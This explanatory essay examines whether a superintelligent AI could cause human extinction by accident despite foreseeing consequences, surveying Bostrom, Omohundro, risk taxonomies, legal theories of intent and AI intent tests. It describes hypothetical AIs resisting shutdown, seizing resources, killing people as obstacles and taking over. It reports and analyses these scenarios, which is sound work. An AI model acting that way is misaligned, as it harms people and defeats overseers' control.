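# Could a superintelligent AI cause human extinction by accident, given that it could foresee the consequences of its actions?

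## The question and the argument from foresight

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including prediction and planning. No such system exists, but for about two decades some researchers have warned that building one could lead to human extinction. Extinction means the death of every human, a narrower outcome than mass death or the loss of human control over society. One reply, the foresight argument, is that a machine so good at prediction would foresee extinction and so could not cause it by accident. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as an accident.

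Suppose a builder puts a hydroelectric dam across a valley, knowing that the water will cover an anthill, though he has nothing against ants. The physicist Stephen Hawking used this example in October 2015 in his answers to Reddit users, which Tegmark (2015) republished in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He argued that a superintelligence would be very good at reaching its goals, so people would be in trouble if those goals differed from their own, even if it bore them no malice.

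Suppose a builder dams a river to supply a town with electricity. The electricity and the filling of the reservoir are both aimed-at outcomes, the first as an end and the second as a means to it. The builder also predicts that the water will drown the ants living there. Their drowning is a foreseen side effect, because his plan does not depend on it. If the ants had moved away the night before, he would have the same power station. Now suppose that the weight of the water sets off a small earthquake along a fault that no survey had found, and a farmhouse falls down. The earthquake is an unforeseen accident, because the builder did not predict it.

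In ordinary usage, it is unclear whether the ants die by accident. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, a news report on the same Reddit session, summed up the example as a warning that computers could "kill us by accident", although the builder knows about the flood. Lawyers and philosophers have formal tests for separating what someone intends from what he merely foresees. For the dam, we can use a rough test and ask whether the plan would have failed if the ants had lived.

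### Intelligence and goals

A machine in the builder's position would need goals. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes it as the goal to which an agent tailors everything else it does. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with something else, as the builder wants a full reservoir because it turns the turbines. The builder is also indifferent to the ants, meaning that he gives their survival no weight when he chooses between plans. He would not go out of his way to drown an anthill, as a hostile builder might, but he would not move the dam ten metres to avoid one either.

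Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine intelligent enough to predict human extinction would not necessarily care about it. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, a system's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which a system can apply to counting grains of sand as well as to curing disease. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover that killing everyone is wrong and be moved by the discovery. Bostrom can answer that even if moral truths exist and move every fully rational agent, a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may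 be irrational, but he can still be excellent at getting what he prefers. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely a real superintelligence is to be indifferent to people, and Bostrom allows that designers might, with deliberate effort, build one that values human welfare.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a harmless goal does not make a system harmless. In a conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only plays chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so a capable enough one would act to stay on. It would also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because they would all help it play better, and it would have no built-in concern for anyone it hurt. Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain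 instrumental goals because these help with a wide range of final goals. Besides survival and resources, his list includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and improving technology. He avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because an agent can pursue these goals without an urge to, just as people file tax returns without one. The thesis has exceptions, since an agent that has no easy way to gather resources may find the effort not worth making, and rivals may have taken the resources already.

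Together, the two theses allow for a machine that doesn't care about people but wants the resources they live on. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would cooperate with people only until it expected to calculate more decimals in a world without them. It might then kill people because they could switch it off, in which case their deaths would be an intended means of protecting the calculation. Or it might cover the farmland with computers and power stations, and people would starve as a foreseen side effect, as in the example of the ants.

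### The argument in four steps

The foresight argument begins with three premises.

1. A superintelligence predicts the results of its actions at least as well as the best human experts.
2. Human extinction is too large a result for it to miss.
3. Whatever an agent predicts, and does anyway, is no accident.

So a superintelligence would not cause extinction by accident, that is, without knowing it. Most people who find the argument comforting want a stronger conclusion, which requires a fourth premise.

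4. A superintelligence that predicted extinction would avoid it unless it aimed at it.

So there is no extinction without intent, which is the stronger conclusion.

Step 3 is true by definition if an accident is an outcome that the agent did not predict. It is false if an accident is an outcome that the agent did not intend, which is how The Independent used the word, because the builder predicted that the ants would drown but did not intend it. The argument therefore works only if "accident" means "unpredicted outcome". In that sense, the weaker conclusion leaves open whether anyone survives, since a builder with perfect foresight could still drown every anthill in the country.

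Step 1 is less secure than it looks, even though prediction is part of what the word "superintelligence" means. Bostrom notes in passing that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain, so a system might outdo everyone in general and still fail to foresee consequences in the domain that matters. Matching the best experts is also a low standard when the experts have no theory of the hazard. The step also covers only superintelligence. An essay in Noema argues that accidental mass death, for instance through unexpected behaviour of AI in autonomous nuclear weapons, is more likely with flawed, less intelligent systems. This is consistent with the weaker conclusion, but it means that the conclusion gives no reason to think the systems that come before a superintelligence are safe.

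Step 2 runs together how large a result is and whether anyone looks for it. Predictions cost time and computing power, and a system has an instrumental reason to pay for one only if the answer could change what it does. Decision theorists express this in a formula that Bostrom cites:

value of information = expected value of the best decision made with it − expected value of the best decision made without it

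The pi machine might have to choose between two ways of cooling its computers, one that yields 100 units of decimals and one that yields 90. If the machine is indifferent to people and does not need them, the better system still yields 100 units even if it makes the air unbreathable. The machine would pick that system whether or not it knew about the effect on the air, so finding out is worth 100 − 100 = 0 units, and it has no reason to do so. A machine could therefore be able to predict extinction but never do so.

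The gap is probably narrow. As long as the machine depends on people for electricity and repairs, or has reason to fear them, their deaths would affect how many decimals it computes, so the prediction would be worth making. It might also discover the danger while modelling the atmosphere for another purpose. Bostrom adds that the formula is idealised and leaves out agents that value knowledge for its own sake.

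Step 4, the claim that a superintelligence would avoid causing human extinction unless that was its aim, is the part of the argument most open to challenge. People who foresee a disaster usually try to avoid it because they care about the victims or expect to be among them. A machine would need a reason of its own, because keeping the Earth habitable for people may require it to give up resources or time. A machine that gives human survival enough weight will make even a large sacrifice, but an indifferent one has no reason to make a small one. Being able to foresee consequences does not determine which kind of machine has been built. It is also not enough that the machine currently finds people useful, because instrumental reasons for good conduct last only as long as the circumstances that create them, and Bostrom warns against relying on them.

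A defender could rescue step 4 by counting every foreseen result as intended, but the stronger conclusion would then mean no more than the weaker one. "No extinction without intent" would be true even if a machine killed everyone the way the builder killed the ants.

Six cases bear on the disputed steps. The first, a machine that misreads its instructions, tests step 1, because a good predictor should know what people meant, and step 4, because it might know what they meant and do something else. The second and third also test step 4. They are a goal that leaves people out, as in the well-known example of the paperclip factory, and industrial growth that visibly makes the Earth uninhabitable. The fourth, a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, is relevant to step 4 because if killing everyone takes long and deliberate effort, a side effect would not be enough to do it.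 The fifth, a danger that nobody predicted, tests steps 1 and 2, which concern how much a superintelligence would foresee. The sixth, the conduct of AI agents in 2025 and 2026, is evidence on whether a machine that can recognise a harm refrains from causing it, though these systems are well short of superintelligence.

### Who expects extinction as a by-product

This years-old dispute flared up again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk above 10 per cent over the next decade, according to *Doomsday tech*, an AFP report in Prothom Alo. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to make such an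 estimate, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Research scientists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give no percentage in *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), but they expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

Such forecasts are little help with the question of accidents, because none of them separates deaths that a machine aims at from deaths that it merely foresees. They also differ in what they mean by "doom". Some people who quote odds mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out. Hinton's remark that AI could get rid of people in countless ways "if it wanted to" is consistent with the stronger conclusion.

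The by-product view is plainest in PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a statement by a campaign group. People destroy the habitats of other animals as a side effect of pursuing their own goals, without hating the animals, and PauseAI expects most goals that a superintelligence might have to be bad news for humans in the same way. According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, some researchers likewise fear extinction through misalignment, without malicious intent. (Misalignment is a system's pursuing goals that its designers did not want it to have.)

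Yet an AI could kill people without malice and still do so deliberately, as a means to its goal. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes the worry as a system that treats humans as an obstacle to its objective. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP that an AI could spread new pathogens if it deemed people to be obstructing its goals. Removing an obstacle is deliberate, so neither account contradicts the stronger conclusion. Russell's other example, the removal of oxygen from the atmosphere, comes closer to contradicting it, because the removal could be either a weapon or a side effect of some industrial process.

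Michael Vermeer of RAND, the doubter who addresses accidents most directly, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that none of the extinction scenarios his team examined could happen by accident. Others object on broader grounds. Gulf News reported that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" and a recruiting aid for AI companies. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that the percentages are unscientific and that people can still control the situation. Business Today also cites a contributor to MIT Technology Review who sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone with current capabilities. That may well be right, and Russell agrees that the fear is not about current systems, but the foresight argument concerns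 a machine that nobody has built yet.

Many experts take neither side firmly. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a study in international law, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) found no scientific consensus on the probability of extinction by AI. They noted that most experts who warn of extinction call the risk unclear and do not claim that it is high.

People who take sides differ mostly over how events would unfold. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including unstated premises. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other, primarily because of differing causal premises and forecasts. One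 podcast is a narrow sample, but two of its guests illustrate the pattern. The AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the catastrophic risks overstated and manageable, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy considers permanent control of a superintelligence impossible to guarantee. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Yampolskiy's premise that an existential failure allows no second chance matters most for unforeseen accidents, because engineers ordinarily learn to prevent such accidents only after some have happened.

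## How risk classifications separate intended from accidental extinction

Most writers on AI risk call an outcome an accident when the developers did not want it. By this definition, an AI that kills everyone on purpose has still caused an accident if its developers did not want it to. In the foresight argument, an accident is instead an outcome that the AI itself did not expect.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguished cases where an AI kills every human by whether the people who turned it on wanted that to happen. He did so in a discussion under Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. Byrnes uses "accident" for any disaster in which the AI does things its designers never wanted, however reckless they were. He added that people new to the subject tend to assume the warnings are about someone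 who wants everyone dead, no matter how often he tells them otherwise.

Byrnes's distinction does not settle what the AI wanted or expected. The table below treats the developers and the AI separately. Most of its examples use the pi machine from the previous section.

| Whose intention | Aimed-at outcome | Foreseen side effect | Unforeseen accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A terrorist group builds an AI to kill everyone. | Companies let their AI systems replace farms with solar panels, knowing that people will starve. | A laboratory asks an AI to calculate pi and does not expect it to hurt anyone. |
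| AI | The pi machine kills people so that they cannot switch it off. | The pi machine covers the farmland with computers, knowing that people will starve. | The pi machine's cooling system poisons the air, an effect that the machine never modelled. |

Any extinction caused by AI fits in both rows. If the pi machine kills people to protect itself, the deaths are an accident that the laboratory didn't foresee, but the machine intended them. Warnings about accidental extinction are usually about what the developers wanted and expected, so replying that a superintelligence would foresee the extinction may not address them.

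### Whose wishes count

In the earliest schemes, the intentions that mattered were human ones. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom grouped accidents and deliberate acts of destruction together as causes of sudden extinction. In one of his scenarios, the only mistake is the programmers'. Someone asks their badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant computer, killing the person who asked.

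*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-cited 2016 paper, distinguished accidents from misuse, in which the people directing an AI system intend the harm. It defined an accident as a case where a designer had one task in mind but the system did something harmful and unexpected. Krueger thinks this distinction was probably a useful simplification at the time, because it made the point that AI could get out of control without anyone misusing it.

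Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the two categories were not enough. In a passage that a commenter quoted under Krueger's post, they proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation people act in. A technology might, for example, make defensive moves hard to tell from aggressive ones, or force people to choose between a system's safety and its performance. Structural risk comes more from incentives and competition than from any one actor's intention or error, so every developer could foresee a disaster that none of them intended.

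Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, added the AI's wishes to the definitions. A bad outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its creators did not, and an accident if the people in power did not want it and it happened through error. A pi machine that kills people in self-defence is therefore a case of misalignment. A pi machine that lets people starve is harder to classify, because it doesn't want anyone to die and has made no error in pursuing its goal. The broader definition of misalignment in the previous section covers both machines.

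Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, doubted that the three labels helped much with realistic scenarios. She imagined a businessman called Bob who is thinking of buying an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his company thrive. He suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as companies buy petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the systems spend the universe's resources on making 21st-century businesses nominally succeed. This looks like misalignment because the AI systems get what they value. It also looks like misuse because Bob chose the outcome knowingly, and it may have been an accident on the part of the legislators who left the decision to him. Grace concluded that Bob and the AI chose it together. Bob foresaw enough, but that didn't stop him, because the harm would fall on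 people he would never meet.

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to do something harmful on their own, and that what happens next will look much the same as if the AI had started it.

Ngo argued that the technical defences also overlap. Companies monitor their AI to catch misalignment and their users to catch misuse, using much of the same equipment. Detecting an AI that will later switch to a different plan is similar to detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model. For policy, he thinks it matters more who the actors are. Openly released models might help terrorists make biological weapons, but they might also help others defend themselves against states, which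 will have capable AI in any case.

Ngo would replace both categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of people and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. He thinks most safety work can be done without knowing which of them is in charge. That may be true of monitoring, but his definition requires an attempt to take power, so it leaves out an AI that poisons the air by mistake.

### Intent to kill and the competence to do it

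The most direct attempt to classify extinction by intent is a decision tree in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the computer scientist Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, which is slightly broader than extinction, but they leave out extinction through falling birth rates.

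1. Did an intent to kill lie behind the deaths? If not, the omnicide is unintentional.
2. If so, did states have that intent?
3. If not, did institutions such as companies have it?
4. If not, did individuals have it?
5. If not, the AI itself had it.

Every omnicide scenario fits at least one category and goes into the first one it fits. If a government and its AI both wanted people dead, the case goes into the government category. The last category therefore contains only cases in which no human intended to kill.

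Critch and Tsimerman wrote a story for each category. In the story of unintentional extinction, machines become the world's main producers and consumers, farming becomes less profitable than covering the land with solar panels, and most of the remaining people starve. Many people in the story see this coming and accept it as an inevitable side effect of progress. "Unintentional" therefore covers foreseen side effects as well as unforeseen accidents. The weaker conclusion would rule out only the accidents.

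Critch and Tsimerman also define intentional omnicide broadly. In the story about states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines, and the fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead. No government wanted that outcome, but Critch and Tsimerman count it as intentional because someone intended to kill some of the victims. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer who also kills bystanders has murdered them too. Their "intentional omnicide" can therefore include extinction that nobody aimed at, which the stronger conclusion says a superintelligence would never cause.

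The rule is hard to apply even to their own stories. In the story classed as unintentional, the machines kill violent protesters "as pests", which is surely intentional. Presumably the category still fits because most of the victims die of hunger rather than in the fighting.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rated six risks on seven scales, including intent and competence. The competence scale records whether the harm comes from a system succeeding at something people do not want or failing at something they do want. Chin rated cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as intentional and competent. Environmental damage and geopolitical conflict were unintentional, with variable competence. Chin rated sudden loss of control, in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and takes over, as competent with variable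 intent, explaining that the AI need not intend the catastrophe as long as it can make and carry out plans that end in one.

Defenders of the foresight argument treat competence as a safeguard, but in Chin's account of a sudden takeover it is the source of the danger, because a poor planner would fail to take over. The ratings are Chin's own judgements, and he acknowledges that the choice of scales is subjective. They are also not entirely consistent, since he describes competence as variable when discussing gradual loss of control, which he considers unintentional, but rates the same scenario "competent" in his summary.

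Such ratings are meant to match risks with remedies. Chin lists checks on customers and the detection of malicious use as remedies for intentional harm, and accountability and the study of past failures as remedies for unintentional harm. Studying past failures can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to do it. His main remedy for sudden loss of control is to halt development in time.

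### The dispute over the word "accident"

Krueger, an AI researcher, objected to dividing risks into accidents and misuse. He thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and he expects companies to deploy AI negligently unless someone regulates them. In his view, calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, because it suggests that nobody could have predicted it. He also objected to the term "misuse" because it suggests that someone intended harm, when almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He wrote that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit.

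Byrnes replied that people often get blamed for accidents. A driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop has had an accident, but people would still blame him. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, had the word in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that with a new technology, "accident" suggests that someone is to blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible. He thought "structural" was the term that sounded as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong.

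Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that if people thought in terms of accidents, they would only ask developers to be more careful and would overlook developers' incentives to be less careful.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected instead that "accident" sounds minor, like breaking a plate. He also disliked "recklessness", another commenter's suggestion, because researchers would examine their own feelings, find no recklessness and conclude that they had nothing to worry about. He wanted them to examine the AI's properties instead. His basic distinction is whether the developers intended the disaster. A would-be dictator who loses control of his AI still belongs under accidents, because his plans make no difference if he can't get the AI to follow them.

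Krueger then asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. Much of the disagreement depends on this. Krueger's own answer was that "a known side-effect is not an accident". This is the same principle as step 3 of the foresight argument, applied to developers instead of to the AI. He uses it to show that people are to blame for a disaster they could foresee, but that is no reason to expect that the disaster won't happen.

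Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse don't cover every case. If two countries each tell an AI to win a war, and the fighting between the AIs kills everyone, he would call it neither. He still thought it was usually clear whether an AI was doing what its designers intended. Krueger was less sure, since it would be odd to say that the designers of the two AIs intended everyone's death.

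### Double effect and oblique intention

Under the doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, it can be permissible to cause a foreseen harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. The good effect must also be in proportion to the harm.

The trolley problem shows why means and side effects might differ morally. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes two versions. In the first, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one man as a side effect. In the second, the side track loops back to the five, so saving them depends on the trolley hitting the man and stopping. People typically judge it less permissible to divert the trolley in the second version.

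The doctrine would not excuse the pi machine for letting people starve. Their deaths are a side effect, but computing more decimals of pi is not a serious enough reason for killing everyone, and an indifferent machine never weighs the deaths against the decimals.

Criminal law is stricter about side effects. Jeremy Bentham called a result obliquely intentional if someone foresaw it but didn't seek it, and English lawyers still use the term. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) illustrates it with an example from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, but he knows they almost certainly will if the bomb goes off. An English jury may find that he intended their deaths if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he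 realised it. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, he would have killed them knowingly.

The bomb might be unreliable. Suppose it has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, and that if it does, the passengers die and the insurer pays. The overall probability of deaths is only 1.5 per cent, yet it would be strange if a bad bomb made them less intentional. Ashton therefore counts a side effect as obliquely intended if either of two probabilities exceeds a high threshold C:

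P(side effect | action) > C

P(side effect | action and intended result) > C

The first probability is 0.015. The second is 1, because the man gets his money only if the passengers die. By the same rule, an AI obliquely intends extinction if it pursues a plan that will probably fail but would kill everyone if it worked.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) ranks the legal levels of culpability below oblique intent. Recklessness is consciously taking an unreasonable risk. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, whether or not one is aware of the risk.

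The foresight argument overlooks recklessness because it assumes that a machine either predicts extinction or does not, when real forecasts are usually probabilities. A developer who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and builds the system anyway is not virtually certain that anyone will die, but may be reckless without intending any deaths. A superintelligence could take the same kind of risk. If its estimate of 10 per cent is exactly right, it will cause extinction in about one in ten such cases, without having known that it would. The weaker conclusion, that a superintelligence would not do this, holds only if the machine is also unwilling to take the risk, because judging the odds perfectly doesn't prevent it from doing so.

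Ashton also points out that some algorithms choose actions without explicitly predicting the results. Model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, has produced superhuman game players that work this way. Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. It is unclear whether this rule would apply to a machine that makes no predictions because it doesn't need them to choose actions.

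### The counterfactual test

The previous section asked whether the dam builder's plan would have failed if the ants had lived. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from a similar test, in which an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action made no difference to whether it happened. They point out that this test fails when someone has two reasons, each sufficient alone. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and either death alone would be reason enough. If Rufus were safe from the bomb, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so by this test he intends neither death. Their solution is to look for the smallest set of outcomes that together explain why he acted.

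*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test to AI systems. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. But he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

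Suppose an AI system runs a factory upstream of a town and cares only about profit. If it dumps the factory's waste in the river, it makes a profit of 100 and poisons the town. Treating the waste first would keep the town safe but cost 10, leaving a profit of 90, so the system dumps the waste untreated.

Now suppose instead that the townspeople are about to vote to close the factory, and only illness will keep them from voting. If the system treats the waste, they will stay healthy and close the factory, reducing the profit to 0. The system dumps the waste in this case too. The table shows how much it would earn by treating the waste if we guaranteed it some of the results of dumping.

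| What we guarantee | Profit from treating the waste, no vote | Profit from treating the waste, vote planned |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 0 |
| The town falls ill anyway | 90 | 90 |
| Treatment costs nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Treating the waste is as good as dumping it only if treatment earns 100. If no vote is planned, making treatment free is enough to reach that figure. The illness adds nothing, so it is not part of the smallest set, and the system did not intend to poison the town. If a vote is planned, the profit reaches 100 only when treatment is free and the town is also sick. Poisoning the town is then part of the system's reason for dumping the waste, so the system intended it.

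If the system did not know that the waste was toxic, the poisoning would be an unforeseen accident. If it did know, the poisoning would be at least obliquely intended, whether or not the factory faced a vote. Ashton notes that an AI is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, but a human manager who knew that the townspeople would almost certainly die could be guilty of murder in either case. If the waste poisoned the world's population instead of the town, the factory that faces no vote would cause extinction as a foreseen side effect.

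The test can seem too lenient when a death is almost the same event as the agent's means. In one of the stories by Critch and Tsimerman, AI systems harvest living things, including people, as fuel and building material. The systems need the carbon in people's bodies, and their plan would work just as well if people could somehow survive its removal. Strictly applied, the test therefore classifies the deaths as unintended, although Critch and Tsimerman count them as intentional and most people would agree. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Counting such deaths as intended makes the stronger conclusion easier to defend, but it doesn't help with the farmland case, where the machines need the land and the starvation is a separate event.

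The test is difficult to apply to a real AI because nobody can directly observe what it values. Ward and colleagues therefore proposed changing the situation and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. They applied this to CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained an AI player on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the player, it ignored the coin and carried on to the right, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going that way.

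They also tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who feared he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it advised him to take the aspirin unless he was allergic. Because its advice changed, the test counts GPT-4 as having intended to get him an ambulance.

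In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew attention to the danger of the request, but a naive reading of the refusal is that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him. Someone who can only watch a system's behaviour may therefore mistake a side effect for the system's aim.

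## A machine that misreads its instructions

Suppose the makers of a superintelligence ask it to make people happy, and it puts everyone on a permanent drip of a drug that causes pleasure. It appears to have misunderstood the request, but a superb predictor should be good at working out what people mean. The foresight argument would therefore be strong if every disaster began with this kind of mistake. The people in this example survive, but in other versions of the story no people are left.

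### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to write that down as a final goal. Whatever he writes, an inventive machine may satisfy it in a way he never considered and would hate. Bostrom called this perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists it among the "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction and so allow no second try.

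A commentary on Bostrom's book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes one of his examples, in which a programmer keeps revising an AI's instructions. The programmer first asks the AI to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. Jokes take more effort, so the AI instead paralyses everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin. When the programmer forbids it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. He then asks it to make people happy, and it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres and leaves them switched on.

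The programmer has given the AI a misspecified goal, a stated or trained objective that differs from what its designers wanted. Each correction rules out one bad plan, and the machine moves on to the next most efficient one. The programmer doesn't anticipate these plans because human habits of thought filter them out before he considers them. A machine without those habits has no reason to treat paralysing someone's face as a stranger plan than telling them a joke.

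### Why sceptics think the story contradicts itself

The psychologist Steven Pinker calls scenarios in which an AI causes disaster by misreading its instructions "self-refuting". In *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published by Popular Science, he argues that they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI to be foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it. He says they also assume that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would foolishly wreak havoc through an elementary misunderstanding.

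Pinker also argues that engineers could not forget to give an intelligent system the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, because that ability is intelligence. He makes the same claim about the ability to tell from context what a speaker intends. A robot told to "kill the light" would shoot it with a pistol only in a television comedy, he says. In a passage reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he considers a system that makes paperclips and is oblivious to every other goal, such as not turning people into paperclips. He calls it "artificially stupid" and thinks no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power.

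Loosemore (2014) argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, named after the machine with the drip, that the scenarios are logically incoherent. He also criticised a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which engineers train an AI to recognise smiling faces and to promote whatever it recognises. Once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, which would presumably use up the matter in people's bodies too. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had objected in 2006 that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

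Loosemore blamed an old picture of AI, in which a machine stores its knowledge as explicit statements, derives more statements by logic and picks the plan that scores highest against a written goal. He argued that the horror stories work only if the machine also obeys a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which no evidence that a conclusion is absurd will make it question the reasoning that led there. But a superintelligence would know that its concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short, so it would not trust itself so completely.

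He then imagined the programmers confronting the nanny. They remind it that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. For the story to continue, the nanny has to reply that it doesn't care. Loosemore thought that no coherent mind could say this while knowing how fallible it was. He expected the machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to weigh a great many weak considerations, as he thinks human minds do, so that no single badly written goal could take over. He pointed out that about seven billion minds already worked this way, while nobody had a working example of a mind driven by a single goal. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an online version of the same essay, was a little more cautious and claimed only that the redesigned machine would probably be safer.

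Engineers might also add a separate program that checks the machine's plans against what they said they wanted. Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. The answer depends on how the engineers build the check. Rewiring the programmers breaks the rules if the machine must get their consent before it does anything, but if it is instead given a satisfaction score to raise, rewiring them is one way to raise it.

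A commenter on Loosemore's online essay objected that the drip and the smiley faces are only illustrations. Designers can guard against any particular disaster once someone has thought of it, but there may be far more possible disasters than anyone can list. That is a good reason not to be reassured by a flaw in one story, but it doesn't answer Loosemore, who claims that intelligent machines would avoid the whole class of such disasters.

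### Knowing what people meant and acting on it

In his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, Rob Bensinger had already replied to an earlier statement of Loosemore's argument. The essay begins with a man who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The man reasons that the superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and that nobody made it hate him, so the disaster is impossible. He has overlooked the possibility that it understood him perfectly but was not built to care what he meant.

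To prevent misreadings, a machine's makers could instruct it to do what they mean, but Bensinger pointed out that they would have to build in that instruction while the machine is still too primitive to understand it. Once superintelligent, the machine could explain how they should have programmed the first version, but that version would already have determined its goals. It might predict that its makers would regret the result and still have no reason to act on that prediction.

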